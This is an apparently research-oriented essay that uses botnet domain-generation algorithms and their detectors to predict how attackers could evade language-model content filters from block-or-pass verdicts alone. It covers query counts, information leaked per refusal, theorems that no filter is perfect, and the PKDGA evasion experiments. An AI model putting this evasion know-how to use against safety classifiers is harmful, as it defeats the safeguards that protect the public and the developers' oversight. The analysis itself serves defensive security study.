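# Evading detectors through their verdicts alone: what botnet domain generation predicts for attacks on language-model content filters

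## Generated domains, their detectors and language-model content filters

A botnet is a collection of malware-infected devices that one operator controls over the internet. To receive commands, each device must find the operator's server. In many botnets, the malware does this with a domain generation algorithm (DGA), which produces many domain names. The operator registers a few of these names so that the devices can reach the server. Network defenders use domain detectors, which are classifiers that decide whether a DGA produced a given name. A detector's verdict is its yes-or-no decision, without a score or a reason. In *PKDGA*, Nie, Shan and colleagues (2022) trained a generator to evade detectors using only such verdicts.

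Companies that run large language models face a similar contest. Many of them use content filters, which are classifiers, separate from the model's own refusals, that block harmful prompts or answers. Someone who wants harmful help can reword a request, submit it again and see whether it gets through. If verdicts alone are enough to train an evasive domain generator, they may also be enough to defeat a content filter. Research on domain detectors has measured this kind of evasion for years, so it is a reasonable basis for a prediction. How far its results apply to content filters depends on what the attacker needs and what information each classifier can use.

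### How a botnet uses generated names

If malware carries one fixed server address, defenders who find it can block the address or take the server down. A domain generation algorithm (DGA) removes that weakness. The operator and the infected devices run the same algorithm from the same starting value, the seed, so they produce the same list of domain names without exchanging a message. The seed can be as simple as the current date. *From Throw-Away Traffic to Bots*, by Antonakakis, Perdisci and colleagues, reports that the Torpig botnet used a letter from the day's most popular Twitter search, so not even the operator could compute the names far in advance.

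The operator then registers one name or a handful. The devices have no record of which, so they go down the list and look up each name in the domain name system (DNS, the internet's directory of names and addresses). Nearly every lookup fails because no such domain exists. Eventually one succeeds, and the device connects to the returned address.

Conficker-C, a variant of a well-known worm, generated 50,000 domain names a day, and each infected machine tried 500 of them, according to Antonakakis and colleagues. An operator who registered a single name would therefore have about a 1% chance of reaching a given machine on any one day. In a botnet of a million machines, that name would reach about 10,000 machines a day.

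The defenders' position is much worse. The operator needs only one registered domain, while the defenders have to block every generated one, as *False Sense of Security* (Drichel and Meyer, 2023) points out. *Towards Robust Domain Generation Algorithm Classification* (Drichel, Meyer and Meyer, 2024) cites a detection rate (the share of malicious inputs that a classifier flags) of 99.98% for the best detectors. If that rate held for Conficker-C, about ten of each day's 50,000 names would pass. An operator who registered one name at random would almost certainly pick a blocked one, but with access to the detector's verdicts, the operator would pick one of the ten that pass.

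This arithmetic somewhat overstates the attacker's advantage, because detectors are used to find infected machines as well as to block domains. A machine that tries 500 names a day, nearly all of them flagged, is easy to spot even if the one name that leads to its server gets through. Drichel and Meyer note that defenders can usually find DGA activity in failed lookups long before a device reaches its server. An operator who wants the devices to stay hidden therefore needs almost the whole list to look harmless. Picking out a few names that happen to pass the detector is not enough for that, which is the main reason to train a generator.

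Defenders who have the algorithm and the seed can compute the names themselves, without a classifier. In *A Comprehensive Measurement Study of Domain Generating Malware*, Plohmann, Yakdan and colleagues (2016) reimplemented the algorithms of 43 malware families and variants and checked the registration status of over 18 million names. But analysts first have to obtain the malware and reverse-engineer it, and Antonakakis and colleagues point out that operators can encrypt it and replace it as often as every hour.

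The recent case of Vo1d, a botnet of Android television devices, shows both how much this approach yields and what it misses. *Long Live The Vo1d Botnet*, a 2025 report from the Chinese security laboratory XLab, traces 21,120 generated names to the 32 seeds behind one malware sample, and over 100,000 names to 258 seeds in all. XLab registered 258 of the names and counted the devices that connected, which peaked at about 1.6 million in a day. It had recovered 256 of the seeds from captured malware. The other two were found from lookup patterns alone, because the same machines repeatedly looked up certain unknown names at about the same time as known Vo1d names (Turing, 2025, *Vo1d Rising*). XLab had first registered a name from one of these two seeds under the wrong ending and counted no infections. After it switched to the right ending, the visible infections in China rose overnight from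 a few dozen to around 20,000.

### Names alone, or names in context

Domain detectors fall into two groups. Name-only detectors examine just the domain name for signs of machine generation, such as unpronounceable letter sequences. DGAs that combine dictionary words leave fewer of these signs. Context-aware detectors also use information from outside the name. *Inline Detection of DGA Domains Using Side Information* (2020) lists the domain's IP address, its geographic location and attributes of the DNS response. Some of this information is available only after the response arrives, so a detector that uses it cannot decide from the query alone.

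The behaviour of infected machines provides other context. Antonakakis and colleagues built a system that groups failed lookups by similarity between the names and by overlap between the machines that looked them up, then combines the two groupings. In 15 months on a large internet provider's network, it found twelve DGAs, six of them previously unreported. In *Proactive Detection of Algorithmically Generated Malicious Domains*, Spaulding, Park and colleagues used the fact that some infected machines look names up before the operator has registered them, perhaps because the machines' clocks are wrong. For one popular malware family, this method identified malicious names with 99% accuracy, in some cases more than 48 hours before registration.

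An attacker who learns from verdicts can test evasions much more easily against a detector that judges only the domain name, because the attacker writes the whole input. When the verdict depends on which machines queried the name and when, submitting a test name does not reproduce the traffic of a working botnet.

Researchers disagree about whether defenders should always use context. Drichel and colleagues cite several studies in which name-only detectors did as well as context-aware ones or better, while running faster and intruding less on users' privacy. Lee, Jung and Jeong (2026), in *DRIFT*, add that contextual signals are often unreliable or missing in practice. But Drichel and Meyer found that leading name-only detectors owed part of their accuracy to accidental regularities in their training data. Removing these made the detectors considerably worse, and the two researchers recovered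 the lost detection rate with a context-aware system. So the high scores of name-only detectors probably overstate how much can be learned from the name itself.

Name-only detectors also become less accurate over time. Lee and colleagues trained three of them on data from single years between 2017 and 2025 and tested each on the years that followed. The detectors missed more and more generated names and flagged more harmless ones. Legitimate naming changes quickly, and roughly a third of the entries in a list of the million most popular domains change within a year. Even the researchers' own detector, designed to resist this decline, mistook a romanised Chinese name, the abbreviation of a Serbian city's transport service and several three-letter domains for the output of malware. An attacker can therefore evade a detector more often just by waiting, without learning anything about it.

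### Where content filters sit

Developers train language models to decline harmful requests, so a model has some defence even without a separate filter. The same network writes both the refusals and the answers. OpenAI says that in training its GPT-5 models it moved from a binary choice between answering and refusing towards "safe-completions", in which the model helps as much as the safety policy allows, for example by answering in general terms without actionable detail.

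A content filter is separate from the language model and has a narrower job. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes its biology filters as smaller automated AI systems that detect certain kinds of request. The filter produces a score, and if the score exceeds a set threshold, the surrounding software blocks the exchange, whatever the model would have done. The two layers can differ greatly in strength. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested a model on jailbreak attempts, which are prompts designed to get past its safeguards. The kinds of attempt tested had been held out from the filters' training. The model alone refused 14% of them, while the system with filters refused over 95%.

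Filters can stand at several points:

- An input filter examines the prompt.
- An output filter examines the answer. The one that Sharma and colleagues built updates its score with every token, or word fragment, so it can stop an answer midway.
- An exchange filter examines the answer together with the prompt that produced it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, adopted this design because some answers look harmless until one reads the question.

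Running a large classifier over every conversation takes a lot of compute, so Cunningham and colleagues used two stages. A first stage that needs little compute screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a more accurate second stage. In one version, about 10% of traffic reached the second stage. In the final design, the first stage is a probe, a very simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations instead of the text. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary of the same work, argues that an attacker will find these activations much harder to manipulate than the model's final output. That is plausible, but an attacker can still influence the probe by writing the prompt that determines the activations.

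Some systems also examine more than one exchange at a time. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI lists safety training, classifiers on the model's activations, real-time scanning of certain conversations, and automated checks for unsafe patterns across conversations "that would not be clear from any single moment". These last checks are batch-level monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many requests or accounts. They are the closest equivalent among language-model filters to a context-aware domain detector, and they create the same difficulty for an attacker, who cannot tell from the verdict on one prompt whether a long series will look suspicious.

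The information a user gets from a block also varies. Anthropic's support pages explain that Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 run classifiers on every request and that a less capable model may answer the blocked ones. One of Fable 5's safeguards, which covered requests about developing frontier language models, at first made this switch without notifying users, who therefore received less than a bare verdict. Fortune (2026) reported in June that, after AI researchers complained, Anthropic made the switch visible and began returning a reason to developers who use the model through its API. According to an Anthropic billing guide, the API labels both filter blocks and the model's own refusals as refusals, but it also names the classifier responsible for a block, which gives developers somewhat more than a bare verdict.

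### What the attacker knows

Nie and colleagues sort DGAs by how much their designers know about the detector, and the same scale fits attacks on content filters. A zero-knowledge attacker uses nothing about the detector and follows a fixed recipe, such as combining random letters. A partial-knowledge attacker can submit inputs and see verdicts but knows nothing else about the detector, which is called verdict-only access. A full-knowledge attacker uses the detector's architecture and parameters to calculate which change to an input will lower the score fastest. Drichel and colleagues regard full-knowledge attacks as the strongest, so they test their defences against them. Nie and colleagues consider verdict-only access realistic for botnets because, they argue, registering a domain usually involves a check whose result the applicant soon sees. The argument is weaker for a detector inside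 a company's own network, because the company has no reason to report the detector's decisions to outsiders. A public chatbot gives every customer some form of verdict unless the developer hides it.

Reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning, can use verdicts to improve a generator. A program tries actions, receives a number called the reward for the outcome, and adjusts itself so that actions that led to high rewards become more likely. It needs no examples of correct answers and no access to whatever computes the reward. For a domain generator, the actions are the successive pieces of a name, and the reward is positive when the finished name passes and negative when it does not. Because the program has so little information, it needs many attempts. If only 0.02% of a generator's names pass at first, it will make about 5,000 attempts on average before its first success. Until then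 every reward is the same, so the generator has no basis for improving.

### How researchers score a detector

The detection rate means little without the false-positive rate, the share of harmless inputs that the classifier flags, because any classifier with a threshold can catch more attacks by flagging more of everything. On a network with 10 billion harmless lookups a day, a false-positive rate of 0.1% produces 10 million false alarms daily. If the same network also carried 10 million malicious lookups and the detector caught every one, half of its alarms would still be false. Drichel and Meyer warn of this effect, the base-rate fallacy, because most names looked up on a real network are harmless, while many test sets contain equal numbers of both kinds. Restricting a detector to failed lookups helps because they make up only about a tenth of the traffic.

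The same trade-off applies to content filters, but their developers can choose to accept many false positives in exchange for a high detection rate, which no internet provider could do when blocking domain names. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would turn away many legitimate users, because it judged that misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

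Many evasion studies report a third measure, the AUC, or area under the curve. It is the chance that a detector ranks a random malicious input above a random harmless one, so 100% is perfect and 50% is guessing. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold. The AUC is convenient for comparing detectors but can mislead about how a particular detector performs in use. The part of the curve with false-positive rates below 0.1% is a thousandth of its width, so it contributes at most 0.1 percentage points to the AUC. Two detectors could both have an AUC of 99% even though, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, one caught 99% of malicious names and the other caught none. When a new generator pushes a detector's AUC down towards 50%, the generator's names have become hard to tell from harmless ones overall, but the AUC alone does not give the share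 that would pass at the defender's threshold.

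## What theory says an attacker can learn from verdicts

An attacker who sees only a filter's verdicts must find an input that passes and still serves the attacker's purpose before running out of time, money or accounts. Theorists have studied this search since the mid-2000s, beginning with spam filters. Some of their results give the number of verdicts an attacker needs. Others show that no filter can catch everything, which is much less useful for predicting attacks.

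### The cheapest accepted input

*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) gave the problem its standard form. The attacker starts from an ideal input that the classifier flags, such as the spam email with the best sales pitch. Every other input has a penalty, which measures how much worse it would serve the attacker. In the simplest version, the penalty is the number of words added or disguised. In a more general version, each change has its own weight, so removing the product's name adds more to the penalty than removing an ordinary word. The attacker has one accepted example and may submit any input and see the verdict. The goal is to find an accepted input whose penalty is at or near the minimum.

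A type of classifier counts as easy to evade if the number of queries an attacker needs grows polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the number of features. Features are the properties the classifier bases its decision on, such as the presence of a particular word. The alternative is usually exponential growth. With 100 features, 100 squared is 10,000, while 2 to the power of 100 has 31 digits.

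Lowd and Meek proved that linear classifiers are easy to evade in this sense. A linear classifier adds up a weight for each feature and flags the input if the total exceeds a threshold, as many spam filters of the time did. If the features vary continuously, the attacker can come within any chosen percentage of the minimum cost. If each feature is simply present or absent and all changes cost the same, the attacker can always evade the classifier with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The second result is more surprising because it holds even though, in that setting, it can be extremely hard to determine whether a given feature ever affects the verdict.

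The two researchers also tried their method on two spam filters trained on Hotmail messages. The median attack took between 9,000 and 261,000 queries, depending on the filter and the attacker's vocabulary, and attacks usually ended within 17% of the minimum cost. But 16% of the runs against one filter and 28% against the other could not start, because the permitted changes to the email's body did not reveal any feature that mattered.

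The attacker's cost function matters as much as the classifier. Lowd and Meek point out that if every input served equally well, the attacker would need no queries, because they could use the accepted example they already have. A botnet operator is close to this position, because one unregistered domain name works about as well as another. The operator's difficulty is producing a whole list that passes. Someone who wants harmful help from a language model has less freedom, because a rewording that passes the filter may also change the answer. The theorems guarantee an input near the minimum cost, however high that minimum is. If even the lowest-cost accepted prompt gets a useless answer, the attacker gains nothing by finding it.

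### From linear to convex classifiers

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended these results to the much larger family of classifiers for which either the flagged inputs or the accepted ones form a convex set. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, which is true of a ball but not of a ring. The family includes linear classifiers and anomaly detectors that accept everything within a fixed distance of normal behaviour.

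The query count depends on D, the number of features, and L, the number of halving steps needed to estimate the minimum cost to the desired precision. L is usually small. If the attacker knows the minimum cost only to within a factor of 1,000, seven steps narrow it to within 10%. The table uses L = 7 in the first row and omits constant and logarithmic factors in the first two rows.

| Convex set and type of cost | Growth in queries | 100 features | 1,000 features |
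|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged inputs; weighted sum of changes | L + √L × D | about 270 | about 2,700 |
| Accepted inputs; weighted sum of changes | D⁵ | 10 billion | 10¹⁵ |
| Flagged inputs; straight-line distance, to within twice the minimum | at least (4/3)^((D−2)/2) | at least 1.3 million | at least 10⁶² |

The first row is close to the best possible, since every method needs at least D queries in the worst case. The second row's query count is polynomial but impractical, since 10¹⁵ queries would take more than 30 years at a million a second. The third row differs from the first only in how it measures the attacker's cost, but that change makes an easy problem infeasible. An attacker facing the third row's problem can still succeed with a modest number of queries by accepting a much worse input. With 1,000 features, that input would have a cost within about 32 times the minimum.

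Nelson and colleagues also showed that an attacker can evade a classifier without copying it. Reconstructing a general convex boundary takes exponentially many queries, but finding a point just across it, close to the attacker's preferred input, often does not. The difficulty of copying a filter is therefore weak evidence that the filter is hard to evade.

That difficulty is disputed for neural networks. Earlier researchers had shown how to recover the weights of simple networks from their final decisions in polynomial time, according to *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025). That paper found that the number of queries can instead grow exponentially with the number of layers, because some neurons almost never switch off, and offered a partial remedy. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) reports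 a speed-up of several orders of magnitude, but on small networks such as LeNet-5, an early image classifier. These methods rely on changing numerical inputs by tiny amounts, which nobody can do with text.

### Assumptions that text filters break

The evasion theorems assume that the attacker knows the features and can submit any combination of them. They also assume that the classifier stays fixed and always returns the same verdict on the same input. Nelson and colleagues themselves list noisy verdicts, partly unknown features and detectors that adapt during the attack as practical obstacles.

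Nearly all of these assumptions fail for a neural content filter. The network computes its features internally from the attacker's words, so to submit a chosen combination of features, the attacker would have to work out which words produce it. Text also changes in whole characters or words, so a halving search often has no input halfway between two others to test. And there is no reason to expect the flagged or the accepted prompts to form a convex set, since the same dangerous request can take many unrelated forms.

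The verdict on the same prompt can also vary. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an output filter may block one answer to a prompt and pass the next. The developer can also retrain the filter during an attack. If the product does not label its refusals, the attacker cannot tell whether the filter or the model refused the request.

Because of these failures, the theorems guarantee neither that an attacker can evade the filter with few queries nor that the defender is safe. Neural image classifiers do not fit the convex theorems either, and *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) showed that an attacker could evade them using only their final decisions. Query counts for neural text filters therefore have to come from experiments.

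### How much a refusal reveals

Simple arithmetic still applies to any filter. If an attacker learns nothing from earlier attempts, so that each attempt passes independently with the same probability p, the first pass takes 1/p attempts on average. The average information in a verdict is p × log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) × log₂(1/(1 − p)) bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with equal odds. The last column of the table assumes that the provider closes an account at its tenth flag.

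| Chance that an attempt passes | Average attempts to first pass | Bits per verdict | Chance of a pass before closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1 | 99.9% |
| 10% | 10 | 0.47 | 65% |
| 1% | 100 | 0.081 | 9.6% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.011 | 1.0% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 0.0015 | 0.1% |

At p = 0.001, an attacker needs 1,000 attempts on average to get a pass, but the number varies widely. The attacker has a 37% chance of seeing no pass in the first 1,000 attempts and needs about 3,000 for a 95% chance of at least one. A pass carries about 10 bits of information and a refusal about 0.0014, so an attacker who loses an account after ten straight refusals has learned about 0.014 bits from them.

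Closing accounts does not change the number of attempts the attacker needs. Someone who can keep opening new accounts will still make 1,000 attempts on average, spread over about 100 accounts. The measure therefore works only as well as the provider can make accounts hard to get or recognise that one person holds many of them. It also depends heavily on how often the filter lets an attempt through. A limit of ten flags stops only about a third of attackers on their first account if one attempt in ten passes, but 99% if one in a thousand does.

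### When attempts are not independent

Real attackers adjust what they submit in response to earlier verdicts, which can greatly reduce the number of attempts. Similar inputs tend to receive the same verdict, so one input that passes is evidence about many others. Suppose 1,000 versions of an input are ordered from most to least suspicious, and the classifier flags all of them up to some unknown point. Testing them in order would take about 500 queries on average. A search that halves the remaining range each time takes about ten, because each verdict is about equally likely to be a flag or a pass and so provides nearly one bit of information. This is why L is so small in the convex theorems.

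Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, measured how the number of queries an attack needs depends on the information in each reply. They tested seven language models with three kinds of attack, including jailbreaks. For attacks that adapted to the replies, doubling the information in each reply roughly halved the number of queries. Attacks that only paraphrased a fixed set of requests needed far more queries and did not follow this relation. Adaptive attacks took about a thousand queries when the model showed only its answers, and a few dozen when it also showed its full reasoning.

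The same paper proposes that an attacker needs at least log₂(1/ε)/I queries, where ε is the chance of failure the attacker tolerates and I is the number of bits leaked per query. This bound cannot hold in every case, because if a single reply removed all the attacker's uncertainty, one query would be enough however small ε was. The measurements are therefore better evidence than the proof for the inverse relation between leakage and the number of queries. They also come from attackers who could read the model's answers, so they probably overstate how well an attacker who sees only verdicts would do.

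All of this applies only once the verdicts have begun to differ. Until then a learner can make little progress, like a domain generator whose names have all failed. Lowd and Meek give an extreme example, a classifier that accepts only two inputs. The attacker knows the less useful one and can find the other only by a lucky guess or an exponentially long search. Each refusal rules out one input and makes similar ones less promising, but refusals do not show the attacker which of two refused inputs came closer to passing.

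In the formal problem, the attacker always starts with an accepted example, and any chatbot user can use ordinary questions for this. These help only if a series of small changes can turn an ordinary question into the harmful one, and if the answers become useful before the filter starts to flag them. Against a good filter, such a series may be hard to find or may not exist. An attacker can also shorten the initial search by starting with an evasion that worked against another classifier (transfer).

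Most of the 1,000 attempts thus come after the first one that passes. If a learner's early attempts pass once in a thousand times and the account closes after ten flags, the learner will usually lose the account before getting a first success to learn from. If early attempts pass once in ten times, the learner will probably get a first success in time and can build on it.

### Why no filter can be perfect

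Researchers have also studied whether a perfect filter is possible at all, regardless of how many verdicts an attacker sees. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, began with Rice's theorem from the theory of computation. By this theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. Language models can write programs, so no filter can correctly separate all harmful programs from all harmless ones.

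According to *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (November 2026), an exact filter exists only if some algorithm can decide which outputs are forbidden, even if the filter is a language model. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (November 2026) proves that no automatic guardrail can block every dangerous program without also blocking safe ones.

These results still allow a filter to catch every dangerous program if its developer lets it block harmless ones too. Anthropic accepted this kind of trade-off when it blocked almost all biology queries. Glukhov and colleagues also concede that Rice's theorem concerns idealised machines with unlimited memory and does not strictly apply to real computers. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* denies that its result makes guardrails ineffective.

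The main theorem in *LLM Censorship* holds for texts of limited length. It assumes that the model can reliably apply any reversible text transformation the user describes, and that the user may be able to undo a transformation unknown to the filter. Any innocent-looking answer could then be a transformed version of a forbidden one. An output filter that must block forbidden content under every possible transformation therefore has to block everything or allow everything.

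This requirement is very strict because it means rejecting any answer that could be disguised. A filter that only has to be right nearly all the time can rely on most answers not being disguised. The theorem also assumes that the filter reads only the output, but an exchange filter also reads the prompt, including any request for a transformation. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not cover filters that combine inputs and outputs, and that they did not consider filters that read a model's internal state.

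Another of their arguments does apply to combined filters. A user can obtain harmless pieces in separate conversations and assemble them into something harmful, and a filter that judges each exchange alone cannot detect the combined result. But the user must already know how the pieces fit together, which limits what a novice can gain. In the extreme case of single letters, the user would have to know the entire text beforehand. Batch-level monitoring is the natural response, although it can only connect pieces that the provider can trace to the same user.

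Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, based their argument on computing power instead. Filters have to be cheap to run, so they usually compute much less than the model they protect. The researchers assumed that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. On this assumption, they proved that some models have harmful prompts that no filter much faster than the model can tell from innocent ones. A companion theorem covers output filters, even ones that run for longer than the model, but it requires a malicious model and a specially constructed standard of harm.

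How much this matters for deployed filters is debatable. Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their prompt theorem may behave in a contrived way, but argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have repeatedly turned into real ones. They cite a 2016 theft of more than $60 million through a flaw that experts had considered a theoretical edge case. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) goes further and attributes many existing jailbreaks to the gap in computing power between the filter and the model.

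Developers can narrow this gap by sending suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier, as Anthropic's researchers did. The prompt theorem also assumes that the filter has no access to the model's internals while it is in use. A developer that filters its own model does not face that restriction. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), for instance, describes detecting harm from the model's internal states. The theorem therefore matters more for a company that puts a lightweight filter around someone else's model than for one that can inspect its own model's internals.

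### Evasions that exist and evasions an attacker can find

None of these impossibility theorems addresses how many verdicts an attacker needs to find an evasion. In Ball and colleagues' theorem on prompts, the attacker needs none, because the model's design already lets the model recover the hidden request. In Glukhov and colleagues' theorem on outputs, the user and the model already share the transformation. An attacker facing a real product has to discover what the model understands and the filter misses, and that search can be long even when many evasions exist.

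Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, studied how many verdicts an attacker needs to cause at least half as many errors as one who knows the classifier completely. Their attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the task and the training method, but not the training examples. Different examples would have produced a classifier with different errors, so the attacker has to find out which of the possible classifiers is in use.

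Each verdict can at best halve the number of classifiers the attacker might be facing, which sets a minimum on how many verdicts the attacker needs. If no single evasion would work against more than one in a million of the classifiers that training might have produced, an attacker who wants to succeed 99% of the time needs at least 20 verdicts, and may need far more. Transfer is most dangerous when one evasion works against most of the possible classifiers, because the attacker may then need no verdicts at all.

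For two artificial tasks, Głuch and Urbanke obtained more informative minimums for the number of queries an attacker needs. One task used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the most similar training example. Its minimum grows at least in proportion to the number of training examples, because errors in one region reveal little about errors elsewhere. The other task used a simple kind of neural network, and its minimum grows at least in proportion to the number of input dimensions. Głuch and Urbanke suggest that neural networks in general, which include most content filters, may be much less secure than nearest-neighbour classifiers against attackers with few queries.

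More broadly, they conclude that a classifier may withstand an attacker with a limited number of queries even where no classifier can withstand an attacker with unlimited resources. So even if a filter can be evaded, its developer can try to ensure that finding an evasion takes more verdicts than an attacker can collect.

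## Experiments that trained domain generators on detector verdicts

In laboratory experiments, a domain generator that learned only from verdicts evaded all six domain detectors its designers tried. How much the verdicts contributed is much less certain, because a far simpler generator that used no feedback also evaded similar kinds of detectors, in tests at a false-positive rate that real networks use.

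### Training against one's own detector

Anderson, Woodbridge and Filar (2016), in *DeepDGA*, built both the generator and the detector it had to evade, so theirs was a full-knowledge attack. They used a generative adversarial network, in which two neural networks train against each other in rounds. One generates domain names and the other learns to distinguish them from real ones. The networks first trained for about 14 hours to reproduce names from Alexa's list of the million most popular websites. Three adversarial rounds of about seven minutes each were then enough, and further rounds brought little improvement.

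Attackers rarely control the detector they need to evade, so the researchers also tested the names on a separate one. It was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and it classified names by hand-picked properties such as length and the ratio of vowels to consonants. The forest caught 48% of DeepDGA's names, compared with 85% to 100% for each of ten ordinary DGAs, even though its training data included DeepDGA's output. The paper describes this as a 25-fold improvement in avoiding detection, but that comparison leaves out the ordinary DGA with the 85% rate. The forest missed 15% of that DGA's names and 52% of DeepDGA's, a difference of about three and a half times. The paper gives no false-positive rate for this test.

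Anderson and colleagues hoped that evasive names would also help defenders with hardening, which means retraining a classifier on evasive inputs so that it resists them. They added DeepDGA's names to the forest's training data and tested the forest on malware families absent from that data. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detection rate rose by four percentage points for three of the ten families and by one point for another, fell by two or three points for two, and did not change for the other four.

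### Full knowledge of the wrong detector

Yun, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Khaos*, also imitated real names, but with short groups of letters. Their generator learned how common groups follow one another in real names, then arranged those groups into new names. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) detector, which reads a name one character at a time, reached an AUC of only 57% on Khaos's names, while a detector based on letter statistics reached 76%. Detection improved once the training data included names from Khaos.

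Nie and colleagues later trained Khaos against specific detectors, with full access to their internals. One version targeted an LSTM and another a convolutional neural network (CNN), which detects short patterns anywhere in a name. The table gives each detector's AUC.

| Detector | Names tuned against the LSTM | Names tuned against the CNN |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 48.54% | 93.88% |
| CNN | 99.74% | 53.84% |

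The LSTM did slightly worse than guessing on the names tuned against it, but it recognised most of the names tuned against the CNN. The CNN separated the names tuned against the LSTM from real names almost perfectly. Nie and colleagues explain that detectors of different designs have different weaknesses, and that each version of Khaos had learned the weaknesses of only one detector. An attacker who studies a substitute detector in complete detail may therefore gain very little against the real one.

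That explanation does not fit all the results. The names tuned against the LSTM also lowered a statistical detector's AUC to about 56%, although they had not been tuned against it. That was lower than its AUC on any of the three ordinary DGAs in the comparison. DeepDGA was trained against a neural network, and its names likewise evaded a random forest. Perhaps a generator that imitates real names closely can evade many detectors, while one that exploits a single network's mistakes evades only that network. Khaos may have imitated real names and exploited a network's mistakes, each to some extent.

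### Learning from acceptance alone

PKDGA, the generator that Nie and colleagues designed, uses reinforcement learning to write a name one character at a time. At each point it has a partial name and a probability for every possible next character. In the paper's formulas, an accepted name scores 1 and a refused name scores 0, and training tries to raise the expected reward:

J = Σ P(name) × R(name)

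The sum runs over all the names the generator could write. P is the probability that it writes a given name, and R is that name's score. Since R is always 1 or 0, J is the probability that the generator's next name will pass. Suppose a generator can write only three names, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the detector accepts only the third. J is then 0.2, and training raises it by making the generator more likely to make the choices that lead to the third name.

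The detector gives no verdict on a partial name, so with longer names it is hard to tell which choices helped the name pass. PKDGA estimates a partial name's value by completing it several times and averaging the verdicts. If 15 out of 20 completions pass, the value is 0.75. This requires neither a score nor a gradient (the direction in which a small change would lower the score fastest). PKDGA can therefore learn from a random forest, which has no gradient for a full-knowledge generator like Khaos to use.

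The averaging requires many verdicts. Nie and colleagues tried between 10 and 20 completions for each partial name, so a ten-character name would take roughly 90 to 180 verdicts. They report that training took about ten hours on one machine with a single graphics card, but not how many verdicts it used. For an attacker who faces limits on attempts or accounts, the number of verdicts matters far more than the computing time.

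### The fall from 91.7% to 52.5%

The researchers trained their detectors on 100,000 popular domain names and 100,000 generated ones, which they drew from an archive covering 93 malware families. They then tested the detectors on 100,000 names from each generator. All six were name-only detectors:

- Three were neural networks: an LSTM, a CNN and a BiLSTM, which reads the name in both directions.
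- FANCI is a random forest that uses 21 properties of the name.
- The statistical detector compares letter patterns with those of legitimate names.
- WordGraph looks for pieces of text that recur across many names.

The table compares PKDGA with two DGAs from real malware. Kraken combines random letters, and Suppobox combines dictionary words. The figures are AUCs, and a lower AUC means better evasion.

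| Detector | Kraken | Suppobox | PKDGA, trained on the LSTM's verdicts | PKDGA, trained on this detector's verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical | 93.4% | 66.5% | 75.9% | 52.8% |
| WordGraph | 80.3% | 80.4% | 79.1% | 55.5% |
| FANCI | 90.8% | 63.7% | 80.3% | 54.1% |
| LSTM | 95.9% | 88.2% | 50.4% | 50.4% |
| BiLSTM | 96.6% | 84.3% | 78.9% | 51.3% |
| CNN | 93.2% | 76.0% | 76.2% | 50.7% |
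| Average | 91.7% | 76.5% | 73.5% | 52.5% |

The paper's main result is that PKDGA reduced the AUC of existing detectors from 91.7% to 52.5%. The higher figure is the detectors' average on Kraken alone, the easiest generator to detect. Suppobox and Gozi, which both combine words, each averaged about 77%, as did Khaos when it could be trained only against the CNN. PKDGA's average AUC was about 24 points lower than theirs, compared with 39 points lower than Kraken's.

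The two PKDGA columns are better evidence of what the verdicts contributed, because the generator and training method are the same in both. Across the five detectors other than the LSTM, the average AUC against PKDGA was 78.1% when it had learned from the LSTM's verdicts and 52.9% when it had learned from those of the detector it faced. Training on the verdicts of the detector it faced therefore lowered the average AUC by about 25 points. The LSTM's verdicts helped PKDGA little or not at all against the other detectors. Suppobox, which did not learn from any detector, averaged 74.2% on the same five, so its names were slightly harder to detect than those PKDGA generated after learning from the LSTM.

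Verdicts alone were also almost as useful as full access to the detector. Against the three neural networks, the average AUC fell to 49.3% with Khaos, which had full access to each one, and to 50.8% with PKDGA, which used only verdicts. Keeping a detector's design secret therefore gives little protection if attackers can collect as many verdicts as they like.

A detector's training data can matter even more than feedback. When trained only on Kraken's names, FANCI had an AUC of 27.3% on Gozi's names, far worse than guessing. Training it on Khaos's names instead raised that AUC to 97.4%, although Gozi had not changed or learned anything. In the same comparison, PKDGA kept FANCI's AUC at or below about 60% whatever the training data, because it could learn from the verdicts of each new version.

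For the same reason, PKDGA could evade detectors trained on domain names it had generated earlier. Nie and colleagues then retrained the generator and the detectors in turn, over several rounds. This raised the BiLSTM's AUC to at least 80%. The detectors that were not neural networks improved less, because retraining could change only part of them, or nothing at all. Even the BiLSTM's improvement requires the defender to have the attacker's current generator, which means reverse-engineering the malware again after every update.

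### Free verdicts and a forgiving measure

The researchers in these experiments got their verdicts from a private name server they had set up with a detector inside it. The server accepted a name if the detector passed it and nobody had registered it before. PKDGA could query this server throughout its training, with no provider to notice the pattern of failures or close its account. An operator who learned from real registrations would have to pay for the accepted names, and it is doubtful that registration reveals a detector's verdict.

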